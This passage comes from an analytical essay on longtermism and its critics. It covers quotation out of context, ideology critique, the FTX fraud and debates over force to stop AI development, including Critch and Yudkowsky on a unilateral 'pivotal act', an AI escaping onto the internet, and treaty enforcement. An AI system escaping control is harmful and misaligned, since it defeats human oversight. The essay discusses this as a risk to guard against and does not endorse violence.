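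His other objection is that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out, and could make a catastrophe more likely even though it is meant to prevent one. A company that intends to disable its rivals will have to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and they will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or, as the staff grows, to trust one another. When employees leave, the plan will become known. Rivals then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the team does get a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before someone stops it.

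Critch thinks humanity should have some means of forcibly shutting down computers in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but that AI developers should not be the ones who plan to build or use it.

A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the alternative. The commenter argued that the two approaches should be judged by which lowers the chance of extinction more, and that aiming to act alone makes success likelier by "multiple orders of magnitude". The criticism about the missing comparison is fair, but the claim about likelihood is very strong. Acting alone can be even a hundred times as likely to succeed only if cooperation has a 1 per cent chance or less. Several people in these discussions did seem to believe that, and one complained that "humanity should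 do X" is not a plan.

The comparison must also account for the risk that a team wrongly believes its AI is safe, orders it to stop the other teams, and causes the catastrophe itself. Critch found support for this worry in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could not carry out a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, posted later in June 2022, Critch says this danger is nearly his whole reason for not wanting any single group to attempt one.

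Yudkowsky answered Critch that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". He added that nobody could tell whether Critch's alternative was less scary until Critch made it less vague. This is a good point, because Critch's regulators would also need some way to stop people who refused to comply. But Yudkowsky's claim to be frank fits awkwardly with his other reason for using the example, that he could deny advocating it, since he was guarded about what a pivotal act would be even though he was frank about how much power it would take.

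### What states may do under a treaty

*AGI Ruin* argued that people could not simply decide against building AGI unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking governments for something close to that. The treaty he now supports would confine the specialised chips that train and run large AIs to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work out a version for MIRI that would keep today's safe AI applications available.

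He defends the use of force to uphold such a treaty in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He describes lawful force as coming from a short list of known sources, and says people can predict and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes, for example, knows the police won't come for them. He says a ban on superintelligence should work the same way, with threats so clear that nobody has to carry them out. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would have the great powers warn it to shut the centre down, and destroy the centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

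That is a claim that harmful means are permissible, like Bostrom's passage on preemptive force. Yudkowsky adds that nothing in the plan requires a nuclear weapon, and he calls the taboo against their first use one of the great triumphs of the period since 1945. This rules out the reading that led him to delete his reply in 2023. It doesn't settle the question he had been asked, because he would still go ahead despite some danger of nuclear retaliation, and he doesn't say how much would be too much.

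Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk, defended the 2023 article in 2026. He said that violence as a last resort is standard for any governance proposal, and that rogue actors who break a treaty bring the consequences on themselves. Most laws are backed by violence as a last resort, but his point about rogue actors overlooks others who might die without having broken the treaty, such as people living near a data centre or in a city hit in retaliation.

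The *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* would have applied its ban to countries outside the agreement, which also raises a legal difficulty. A commenter on a forum copy knew of no treaty that permits force against a country that hasn't signed it, unless that country attacks first. The United Nations Security Council could authorise such force, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. Without that authority, a strike might be illegal even if it were "lawful" in Yudkowsky's sense because the country had received fair warning.

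### What private people may do

Yudkowsky rejects private violence outright. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after an attack on the home of OpenAI head Sam Altman, he says Altman should have nothing to fear beyond the ordinary force of the law, the same as everyone else. He ends the essay by wishing to save everyone, "Sam Altman too".

He argues mainly that such violence can't work. If the head of an AI company changed his mind, the owners would replace him. If one company closed, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. No single researcher has knowledge the field depends on, so someone else would make the next advance a few months later. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, because in his view superintelligence would arrive a little later and kill everyone anyway. Only a rule that applies everywhere could prevent that,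 and violence makes such a rule less likely by reducing public sympathy for the movement. He adds that movements committed to nonviolence have succeeded more often, especially in states with working police.

Some people say that anyone who truly believed in the danger would turn violent. He replies by comparing the believer to a parent whose child has terminal cancer. However certain the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't cure the cancer. A commenter objected that puppies don't cause cancer, whereas an attacker would see his target as one of the causes of the danger. This is a weakness in the comparison, but the argument about replacement already answers the objection.

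Other commenters disputed the history. One, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40 per cent confident that violence backfires. Another suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish findings that violence works. A third cited Parliament's war against Charles I to reject Yudkowsky's link between legitimate force and the state. This commenter wrote that we shouldn't even hope for sane people to refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The analogy is poor because Parliament could raise an army and govern a country, while a lone attacker can do nothing about AI projects elsewhere. But the comment shows that a reader can accept Yudkowsky's account of the danger and reject his conclusion about violence.

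*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, argues that governments should ban the development of superintelligent AI. In a Truthdig review, Torres says that the two would accept military action that risked killing billions in a nuclear war. This is again a claim about what states may do. Torres is hostile to the book throughout the review but quotes nothing from it that invites private violence.

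The most damaging quotation on this subject is about bombing a laboratory, not about AI. Torres reports in Truthdig that someone asked Yudkowsky whether, in 2019, he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory that studied pathogens. He replied that there was about a 50 per cent chance the laboratory had killed a few million people, and said of bombing it if he could do so in secret, "I probably do and then throw up a lot". He added that doing it openly wouldn't be worth the damage to his credibility on AGI.

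The question gave him hindsight that nobody could have had in 2019, and he joked about having better uses for a time machine. But he was still claiming that it could be permissible for a private person to use harmful means, and the reason he gave for holding back was the effect on his reputation. Torres accuses him of talking out of both sides of his mouth. His answers are consistent, however, if he judges violence mainly by whether it would work. He thought the bombing might have saved millions of people, but he thinks attacks on people who work on AI would save nobody.

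In the 2026 essay he deliberately relies on that argument because it should persuade even people who have thrown away their morals. He is probably right that it reaches readers whom a moral appeal would not. Its weakness is that it depends on a forecast about the AI industry, and a desperate reader might trust his own forecast more. A side constraint against killing would give that reader a reason to stop even if he were convinced his target was irreplaceable.

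## What context changes and what it does not

Yudkowsky deleted his remark about survivors because he worried about how people would read it. Defenders of the other writers say critics have already misread those writers, mostly by leaving out context. Every quotation leaves out some context, so this complaint is weak without a way to tell which omissions matter.

In *Wrenching from Context*, the argumentation scholars Walton and Macagno (2009) define the fallacy of that name as unfairly attributing to someone a commitment they never held. A commitment is a claim that others can hold a person to because the person made it or said something that implies it. For example, in 1996 a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying there was "no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had spoken those words, but he was describing what tobacco company scientists would claim, and he went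 on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer.

In a milder case, Lyndon Johnson quoted Thomas Jefferson when signing a health research bill in 1965. Jefferson had called the care of human life and happiness, "and not their destruction", the only legitimate object of good government. Jefferson was talking about keeping the peace. Johnson changed the subject by dropping the words about destruction, but Jefferson would hardly have denied what remained. Walton and Macagno hesitate to call this a fallacy.

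The test is whether the author still makes the claim the critic attributes to them once the missing words are restored. The answer depends on the claim. Bostrom's sentence about ripples is fair evidence that he thinks past wars were minor compared with extinction, but it is no evidence that he would permit a war.

### Conditions, neighbouring sentences and "other things being equal"

Leaving out a stated condition usually changes the claim, unless the author accepts the condition anyway. In 1985 the journalist Sidney Blumenthal wrote that people "on the right" widely regarded Gregory Fossedal as the most promising journalist of his generation. An advertisement for Fossedal's book later quoted Blumenthal without those three words, which made one political camp's opinion look like general acclaim. Torres similarly quotes "priority number one, two, three and four" without "For standard utilitarians",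 which turns what one theory implies into advice for everyone.

A neighbouring sentence may limit a claim or only soften its tone. In March 2003 newspapers quoted President Jacques Chirac as saying that France would vote against war in Iraq "regardless of the circumstances". The rest of his sentence explained that France saw no grounds for war "this evening", so he was describing one vote, which the papers made look like a permanent policy. Bostrom says that people should perhaps view both extinction and a collapse of civilisation as "unimaginably bad". Including that remark removes the suggestion that he recommends indifference to a collapse, but he still claims that extinction would be worse.

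The phrase "other things being equal" changes what an author advises but not the comparison the author makes. A dietitian who claims that brown bread is healthier than white, other things being equal, can stand by that claim and still tell a patient who can't digest bran to eat white. Beckstead's use of the phrase means that he isn't telling donors to abandon poor countries, but he still claims that saving a life in a rich country does more good than saving one in a poor country when everything else, including the cost, is the same.

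### Other writings and conduct

An author's other works can show what they believe, but can't change what they wrote earlier. If the two conflict, the author has changed their mind or is inconsistent. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns against harmful means. This shows that he rejects the permission critics infer from the "simply ignore" sentence, but it doesn't change the method for ranking options that he and Greaves described in 2019.

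It also matters whether a reader could have been expected to know the other works. Balwit's evidence that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist comes from three papers that Torres hadn't quoted, and Torres replies that Bostrom doesn't say so in the papers under discussion. A reader who didn't know the other three papers can be excused for calling Bostrom a consequentialist, but not for repeating it after someone has pointed to the evidence.

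Conduct is even weaker evidence, because people can act against a claim without withdrawing it, as a doctor does when she smokes but advises her patients not to. Beckstead's gifts to charities in poor countries make it unlikely that he wanted donors to favor rich countries, but they don't change his comparison of ripple effects.

Walton and Macagno point out that listeners presume a quotation is accurate, so the person quoted has to prove otherwise. The psychologist Matthew McGlone, who studied quotation out of context in 2005, found that a false impression can persist even after people have read the original passage. A critic writing in a magazine should therefore include short qualifications from the start, since few readers will look up a philosophy paper and a later correction may not remove the false impression.

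### Philosophers and trolleys

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit makes the broader complaint that Torres quotes academic philosophy papers and judges the sentences as though they were direct advice for policy or everyday life. If people read other philosophers this way, she adds, they would worry about letting professors get too close to trolleys. She is referring to puzzles in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one.

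Genre can change what a passage claims. In 1989 several newspapers reported that Vice-President Dan Quayle regretted not having studied Latin harder before he toured Latin America. A congresswoman had made up the story as a joke, and had told her audience so. Philosophers, similarly, often suppose things they don't assert, to see what follows. The test of endorsement is whether the author draws the conclusion in their own voice. Bostrom uses the "freedom tag" as an illustration and doesn't recommend it, but he is advising states when he says that a preemptive strike can be a responsibility.

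But the trolley comparison doesn't help Balwit much. A philosopher who concludes that a bystander may divert the trolley normally believes that the bystander may kill one person to save five. People don't fear these philosophers, because runaway trolleys are rare and philosophers don't control them. The genre makes it less likely that anyone will act on the claim, but it doesn't make the claim less sincere.

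Torres makes a similar point in *A Harmful Idea*, arguing that the study of existential risk, like climate science, has an activist side that aims to change the world. Some of the authors have also had practical influence, since Beckstead became a grantmaker and Ord has advised the British government. Balwit herself says that about $200 million a year was going to longtermist causes. If the arguments are too abstract to guide action, they can't guide that spending either.

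Torres is therefore more persuasive in this exchange, at least about priorities. It is reasonable to ask what would happen if a funder followed Bostrom's arithmetic, but that funder would give money to research on AI or pandemics. An author's influence makes a mistaken argument more dangerous, but the argument still lacks the premise that anyone may kill for the sake of the future.

### Torres's answer to Balwit

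Torres's main reply to the charge of selective quotation is that the articles criticise the view Bostrom sets out, whether or not he holds it. Torres cites Singer as a precedent because Singer also writes about Bostrom's "view". A critic can show that a view has dreadful implications without showing that anyone believes it, but then the qualifications matter even more, because they determine which view is being criticised. In the passage Torres quotes, Singer kept Bostrom's word "assume" when reporting how Bostrom values future lives, whereas Torres had cut the corresponding words from the sentence about priorities.

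Cutting the words "For standard utilitarians" also weakened Torres's own case, because they would have been useful evidence for Torres's claim that this kind of longtermism depends on total utilitarianism.

Torres has a better answer about the missing "unimaginably bad" sentence. Torres says that the phrase does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's writing as a whole, while "existential risk" and "maxipok" matter a great deal. Torres is right about priorities, because maxipok gives weight to a recoverable disaster only through its effect on existential risk. But Torres's accusation was about attitudes, and a critic who thinks Bostrom's sentence about his attitude is hollow should quote it before dismissing it.

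Balwit had objected that Torres relied on three sentences from Beckstead's long dissertation, and that Ord might have been praising any of the other pages. Torres replies that if someone called a book the best ever written, and its author mentioned in passing that Jewish space lasers started California's wildfires, people would reasonably have questions. Torres thinks Beckstead's case is worse, because his remark follows directly from the dissertation's argument.

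The reply about length is right, since an author can mean a single sentence as seriously as a chapter. But the remark depends on both the dissertation's main thesis and Beckstead's claim about ripple effects, and Ord could reject that claim while admiring the rest.

Torres's most convincing argument is about the phrase "other things being equal". Torres says that if a theory implied we should kill babies, something would be wrong with it even if practical considerations always stopped us. So Balwit's point that donations go further in poor countries doesn't answer an objection to the comparison itself. But Torres again restates the comparison as a claim about whom we should "care more" about.

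Walton and Macagno would call that a straw man, a term they use for distortion by paraphrase. In one of their examples, the Dutch politician Wim Kok suggested a form of national service in social welfare, and a newspaper announced that he wanted forced labour. Balwit makes the same kind of mistake when she says Torres equates not calling climate change an existential risk with not caring about it at all. Torres denies having said this, and elsewhere Balwit quotes a milder claim, that we "ought not to worry much" about problems that aren't existential risks.

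She also says Torres argues that all longtermists are utilitarians. A commenter on her post pointed out that Torres had called the effective altruism movement "deeply utilitarian, at least in practice" and had anticipated the reply that some longtermists aren't utilitarians.

Torres also complains that Balwit ignores many of the worst quotations. Balwit says at the end of her post that she cut a section on surveillance and preemptive war to keep the post short. The passages on those subjects bear most directly on harmful means, so omitting them leaves a serious gap in her defence.

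Quoting longtermists in full would not settle all of the disagreement between Torres and Balwit. Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. She says this would be bad both because people who wanted children would grieve and because nobody would later be there to enjoy music or laugh at a joke. Torres answers that the absence of future people wouldn't be bad, because people who never exist can't miss anything. A sympathetic commenter also rejects Balwit's claim about future people, and advises her to present it as her own view since some longtermists don't share it.

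### Whether later authors have left Bostrom behind

Belfield instead accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom, but argues that later writers have restated longtermism so that it no longer needs Bostrom's assumptions. It doesn't need enormous numbers of simulated people, for example, because trillions of people could live on Earth in the future. Belfield also thinks Ord's definition of existential risk, the destruction of humanity's potential, avoids Bostrom's commitment to a posthuman future. Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential before making irreversible changes. If people then chose to stay human and never leave Earth, Belfield says, longtermists wouldn't necessarily regard that as a catastrophe.

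This is a real change, though it may not go as far as Belfield suggests. Balwit quotes Ord as wanting to avoid "forever preserving humanity as it is now". She thinks he objects only to taking the choice away from future generations. But a generation that freely decided to stay as it was, and made that decision permanent, would take the choice away from its descendants. Belfield's "not necessarily" does not settle that case.

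The division between early and late work is also unclear. Bostrom published the surveillance paper in 2019, only a year before *The Precipice*. That same year, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that we could often "simply ignore" the first hundred years. Belfield says he rejects Bostrom's surveillance proposal, but the paper's date doesn't show that other longtermists have moved on from it.

A movement can keep citing a founding text after abandoning part of it. Biologists still cite Darwin, though they gave up his theory of heredity, and this causes no confusion because they say openly which part was wrong. Walton and Macagno similarly argue that a person has to make an implicit commitment explicit before withdrawing it. Greaves and MacAskill did not comment when they dropped their sentence about ignoring the first century, so readers couldn't tell whether they had changed their view or only their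 wording. Forethought's article against maxipok is a better model, because it quotes Bostrom's rule with its condition and then argues that the rule is mistaken.

Citing Bostrom doesn't commit later authors to everything he wrote. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" only in 2017, fifteen years after the "ripples" paper. Torres told forum readers that the target was "Bostromism", and Bostrom's early papers are fair evidence about that. But the Aeon essay was titled *Against longtermism*, and a critic of longtermism as a whole has to show which of Bostrom's claims later authors still accept.

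### Arguments about persons

In 1996 Bostrom, then a student, made a racist claim about intelligence and used a slur in an email to a mailing list. He apologised publicly in January 2023, saying he completely repudiated the email and that it didn't represent his views then or now. Critics, including Torres, said the apology didn't clearly reject the claim about intelligence, and they used the email to interpret his later work. Bostrom has since reported that an Oxford University investigation concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

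The email is evidence about what Bostrom was willing to write in 1996, and a reader might reasonably consider it when interpreting an ambiguous passage about race or heredity. It doesn't clarify the disputed passages about extinction. Multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> lives by a risk of 10<sup>-8</sup> gives the same answer whoever does it, and the objections to relying on that answer don't depend on the author's character.

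Torres's opponents make the same kind of argument. Under Belfield's post, a researcher whom Torres had called a white supremacist said that Torres's criticisms were insincere and came from personal grievances. A co-director of the Cambridge centre where Torres had been a visitor said Torres had misrepresented the visit as employment. Torres denied this and accused the co-director of lying, saying that the only error was an outdated Facebook profile, which Torres corrected when told. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres in turn suggested that a forum prize gave Balwit a financial motive. The prize had been discontinued, and Torres later apologised for the error.

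An author's honesty matters when readers have to take the author's word. It matters for Torres's statement that colleagues withdrew from joint projects out of fear, and equally for Balwit's assurance that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm. It matters much less for a quotation from a published paper, which anyone can check. If an author had a record of careless quotation, readers would have good reason to check the next quotation, but not to assume it is wrong.

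The co-director who complained about Torres's conduct also treated the two questions separately. He called Torres's approach hostile and said it put people off the discussion. But he thought it reflected a valid concern that a field founded mainly at elite British universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area had assumptions that people from other backgrounds might be best placed to challenge.

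## Reading philosophy as ideology

Checking a quotation against its context shows what an author is committed to. Critics of longtermism also want to know what happens when people with money or power adopt its ideas, whatever Bostrom or MacAskill meant. They can't learn this from fair quotation, because ideas often have effects their authors never intended.

Philosophers who study such effects use "ideology" critically, for a body of ideas that they judge by the interests and conduct it serves as well as by its truth. Sally Haslanger, describing Tommie Shelby's account of racism, writes that an ideology misguides us by definition, since it "distorts reality and produces or supports injustice". *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) sets out Raymond Geuss's three kinds of criticism. In an epistemic critique, the fault lies in how people form and spread the beliefs. In a functional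 critique, it lies in what the beliefs do, above all when they support an unjust social order. In a genetic critique, the history of the beliefs gives us reason to reject them. César Cabezas describes one suspect history, in which people embrace an ideology because it lets them think well of themselves or keep a dominant position, often without realising that this is why.

Critics of longtermism claim that its ideas are false, that they serve the powerful, and that they make atrocity more likely. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence, as Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) shows. Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and that relief for the poor therefore mostly adds to their number. Records of births and harvests count against him, since the population has grown about eightfold since 1800 and people on average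 eat better. Whether his theory served the powerful is a separate question, which depends on who gained from it. Supporters of England's harsh Poor Law of 1834 drew on his argument, and the law saved property owners money.

Whether the theory led to deaths depends on what officials did and why. Charles Trevelyan, who ran British relief during the Irish famine of the 1840s, had studied at the college where Malthus taught. He provided little relief, and about a million people died. But he also believed in free markets and saw the famine as the work of Providence, and historians still disagree about how much each belief mattered. The theory's truth doesn't depend on how much money it saved property owners or whether it led to deaths.

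People have also used the word "ideology" to express opposite fears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conservatives have used it as an insult for deliberate efforts to reform traditions and practices. Buchanan and Levinson explain that Marxists use it for ideas that make the existing order look natural, so that nobody tries to change it. Torres mostly fears that longtermists will do terrible things to remake the world, while Crary mostly fears that they will leave it as it is. Both fears could be justified, but evidence that longtermists are complacent is not evidence that one of them will commit a massacre.

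### The critics' readings

In a 2021 Current Affairs article, Torres calls longtermism something like a secular religion that worships "future value". Torres borrows the phrase "secularised doctrine of salvation" from Thomas Moynihan, a historian at Bostrom's institute, who had used it approvingly. Torres thinks longtermism appeals to rich people because it gives them an excuse not to worry much about poverty or climate change and a reason to think they are better people for it.

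Torres's example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn told an interviewer that climate change wouldn't be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", and has also said that getting AI right would make the other risks much more manageable. His statement about the climate is a factual claim that a climate scientist could agree with without accepting longtermism. It becomes an excuse for neglecting climate change only if one adds that problems short of an existential catastrophe can wait.

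The comparison with religion describes the structure of the belief, which includes last days and a paradise, but it isn't enough to predict how believers will behave. For example, Jehovah's Witnesses expect the present world to end soon, yet they refuse to fight in wars.

In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with the journalist Esther Menhard for the German site netzpolitik.org, Torres described how belief might lead to violence. The danger, Torres said, comes when a sincere believer sees utopia on the horizon and other people standing in the way. Torres says that the ingredients that let earlier utopian movements justify violence to themselves are "right at the core of longtermism". Torres knows these circles well, having written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and assisted the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But the account doesn't explain why most believers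 in most utopias never hurt anyone.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres apply the word "ideology" to a family of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym they coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they ask why companies are trying to build AGI at all, and trace the goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the movement evade accountability.

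An idea's origins alone are weak evidence against it. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, and scientists of every political opinion still use his correlation coefficient. Criticism based on origins is stronger when part of the old doctrine survives in the new one. For example, the list of existential risks in Bostrom's 2002 paper includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity will grow less intelligent because less intellectually accomplished people have more children. Eugenicists had the same fear, though Bostrom thinks it unlikely to matter because the process would be slow, IQ scores have been rising and genetic engineering is coming. A reader can fairly object to that entry, but the objection doesn't apply to asteroids or pandemics.

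Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the acronym can help outsiders see what premises these groups share. It objects that Torres treats anyone who believes one of the seven doctrines as believing the rest, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Attributing the whole bundle to someone therefore requires showing that they hold all of it.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary says that the movement has succeeded because it is compatible with the economic arrangements that made its donors rich, not because its moral thinking is good. On her account, it treats the economy as beyond criticism and lets donors see themselves as saving the world rather than as complicit in its injustices. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere, but says this is no defence of the movement. If her charge is about effects, she is right, because sincere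 donors can do as much damage as cynical ones.

Crary (2026) extends the argument to AI companies in a talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. She says that longtermists present AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, and that this encourages people to play down the harm AI companies already do. She quotes Elon Musk, who said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy", and who called Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" probably the most important paper ever written. She also reports that the Future of Life Institute received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

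Some groups that received the money did not support the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky's institute advocates a ban. Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company the same year. Crary's reading fits Musk much better than it fits the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to fund.

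Crary also says that people who fear an AI takeover often oppose other kinds of regulation because racial justice and related issues don't seem to them "as existentially serious". The quoted words are from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research who left Google in 2023, who was comparing Gebru's concerns with his own. He made a value claim by ranking the dangers, but he did not oppose regulating those he ranked lower.

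Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, puts more effort into showing that the forecasts are wrong. In *More Everything Forever* he describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which reduces every problem to a technical one, suits its backers' business interests and promises escape from human limits, including death. He argues that Mars is a terrible place to live and that growth can't continue for ever in a finite universe. If he is right about space and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill lose their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives. They would still have their restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, which is ten billion times smaller but assumes neither space settlement nor digital minds, so he could be right about both without refuting their argument.

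### Singer's warning

In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021), whose work inspired effective altruism, responded to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky had argued that people alive today might determine whether life spreads through the galaxy. Singer granted that this could be true and asked what should follow. He wrote that Marx's vision of communism had given Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis had thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" was sufficient reason to exterminate people.

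Singer added that he wasn't suggesting any current proponent of these ideas would "countenance atrocities". But he said Marx had never contemplated that a regime governing in his name would terrorise its people. Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people alive now or soon, such as educating them and helping them escape poverty. These would do good even if this century turned out not to be special.

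The comparison with Marx is less apt than it looks. *The Communist Manifesto* says openly that communists can attain their ends only by forcibly overthrowing all existing social conditions, so Lenin didn't have to add a premise about violence, though he went far beyond anything Marx described. The closest parallel in Bostrom's work is his advice about preemptive force, which Singer doesn't mention. Lenin also quoted Marx constantly, so historians can show which passages he used and for what purpose.

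Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised other objections. One said that the argument proves too much, because someone could have warned the young Singer that people might use the suffering of billions of farmed animals to justify genocide. Another distinguished between a philosophy being false and its being dangerous, and suggested that if a view is only dangerous, people should discuss it carefully instead of rejecting it. This reader also thought it arbitrary to compare longtermism with utopian ideologies rather than with movements that widened the circle of people who count morally.

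Singer was giving advice about means, not trying to refute longtermism, and these replies show that he hasn't refuted it. Someone could follow his advice and still believe everything Bostrom wrote about the size of the future. Another commenter, answering the objection about animals, noted that some moral views rule out atrocities on principle, while a utilitarian can rule them out only by predicting their consequences. So causes with high stakes are not all equally open to abuse. Longtermists also claim to act for people who can never complain, whereas workers could at least protest against a government that claimed to rule for them.

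### Can a disavowal count as evidence?

Defenders of longtermism often say that it comes in many versions. Crary replies in a note to *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that her argument applies to both the weak and strong versions. Her complaint about unjust institutions may apply to both. But she also writes that lowering the risk of extinction would seem important enough to "justify almost any means". That claim depends on the astronomical number of possible future lives being decisive, and someone who treats the far future as one priority among several has no reason to accept it. Her better point is that MacAskill defends the weak version in his popular book and the strong version in academic work.

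Critics face a harder problem when a longtermist denies the implication. If they treat the denial only as a sign of how well the ideology is hidden, nothing a longtermist says could count against the charge, and evidence could no longer settle it. Critics can avoid this by giving a reason to doubt the denial that doesn't depend on the ideology charge. For example, when MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, Crary calls this empty rhetoric because the remedy he recommends is donating to effective non-profits. Readers can check what he recommends, even if they disagree with her about non-profits.

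Crary also reports that Beckstead has publicly answered the charge about rich and poor countries. In a note added to page 11 of his dissertation, he denies that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and says that for public health it is generally best to prioritize worse-off countries. Crary says he still hasn't disavowed the reasoning. Both are right, because the note gives the practical advice that the original passage lacked but leaves his comparison of ripple effects in place.

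Buchanan and Levinson ask how critics themselves can know that their claims aren't distorted if ideology distorts how everyone in a society thinks. They suggest studying people who did see past the beliefs of their time, such as the first British abolitionists. Longtermists would welcome that example, since MacAskill presents their movement as an extension of the ideals behind civil rights and women's suffrage. Crary finds that claim farcical. Longtermists and their critics both believe they have noticed an injustice that most people can't see, and judging between them still depends on whether their claims are true.

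### What funders and officials have done

There is plenty of evidence that wealthy people accept longtermist claims about priorities. According to Crary's essay, the FTX Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill advised the fund and had ties to both organisations. This supports Crary's concern about unaccountable influence, but paying for research and fellowships is not a harmful means.

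Torres has also warned that longtermism is influencing the United Nations and would shape its 2024 Summit of the Future. The summit did adopt a Declaration on Future Generations, whose commitments concern peace, poverty, human rights and the environment. A government can accept all of them without believing that the far future outweighs the present.

There appears to be no known document in which a funder, company or official cites one of the disputed passages to justify killing, injuring or coercing people. The place to look for one would be a decision by a powerful admirer of Bostrom that led to many deaths. In February 2025 Musk, who was leading a drive to cut US government spending, boasted of feeding the foreign aid agency USAID into a wood chipper. Cavalcanti and colleagues later projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts could cause more than 14 million deaths by 2030. But Musk justified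 the cuts by calling the agency wasteful and criminal, not by appealing to future people. He may have had other, unstated reasons, but that would be a guess.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

The fraud at FTX comes closest to what the critics predicted. MacAskill had met its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2012 and encouraged him to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job to donate the earnings. In a 2023 interview with Current Affairs, Torres explained that MacAskill defended such jobs even at harmful companies, arguing that someone less generous would otherwise take them. The interviewer, Nathan Robinson, recalled that MacAskill ruled out being a concentration camp guard, which he thought nobody should do whatever the consequences. Robinson found this exception unconvincing, but it shows that MacAskill did accept a constraint.

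Within days of the exchange's collapse, Torres argued in Salon (2022) that longtermism could "justify" acts much worse than the fraud Bankman-Fried appeared to have committed to get rich for charity's sake. Torres was inferring his motive. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and he was later sentenced to 25 years. The trial also produced better evidence of his motive. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that framework. She was a cooperating witness who hoped for a lighter sentence, but his earlier public statements make her account easier to believe.

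In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, provided the second Earth was additional, and would keep taking it. Each bet multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten bets, the expected value has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 840. When sentencing Bankman-Fried, the judge mentioned Caroline Ellison's testimony about a similar coin flip.

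Ellison testified under oath that Bankman-Fried, a major longtermist funder, rejected side constraints, and he himself said that he accepted fanatical gambles. The evidence doesn't show that either belief caused the fraud. Bankman-Fried denied stealing, so he never offered a moral justification for it, and much of the customers' money went on investments, loans, property and political donations. In messages to a Vox reporter after the collapse, he agreed that his talk of ethics had been largely a front, though he said that wasn't all of it. If it was a front, his case fits Crary's view that the philosophy flatters rich people better than Torres's view that it drives believers to extremes. Ellison's testimony also didn't concern Bostrom's calculations, and a utilitarian who gave everything to malaria charities could have reasoned about lying and stealing in the same way.

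### Attacks and threats since 2025

The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is more direct evidence about violence. Someone threw a firebomb at the house, and federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas. According to their complaint, he carried a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. If these allegations are accurate, a belief about existential risk was part of the attacker's stated reason. Like Yudkowsky's case for a halt, that belief doesn't depend on estimates of future lives.

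The previous November, OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat. According to the protest group Stop AI, one of its founders had assaulted a colleague and abandoned nonviolence, and the group had warned the police because it feared he might attack people at AI companies.

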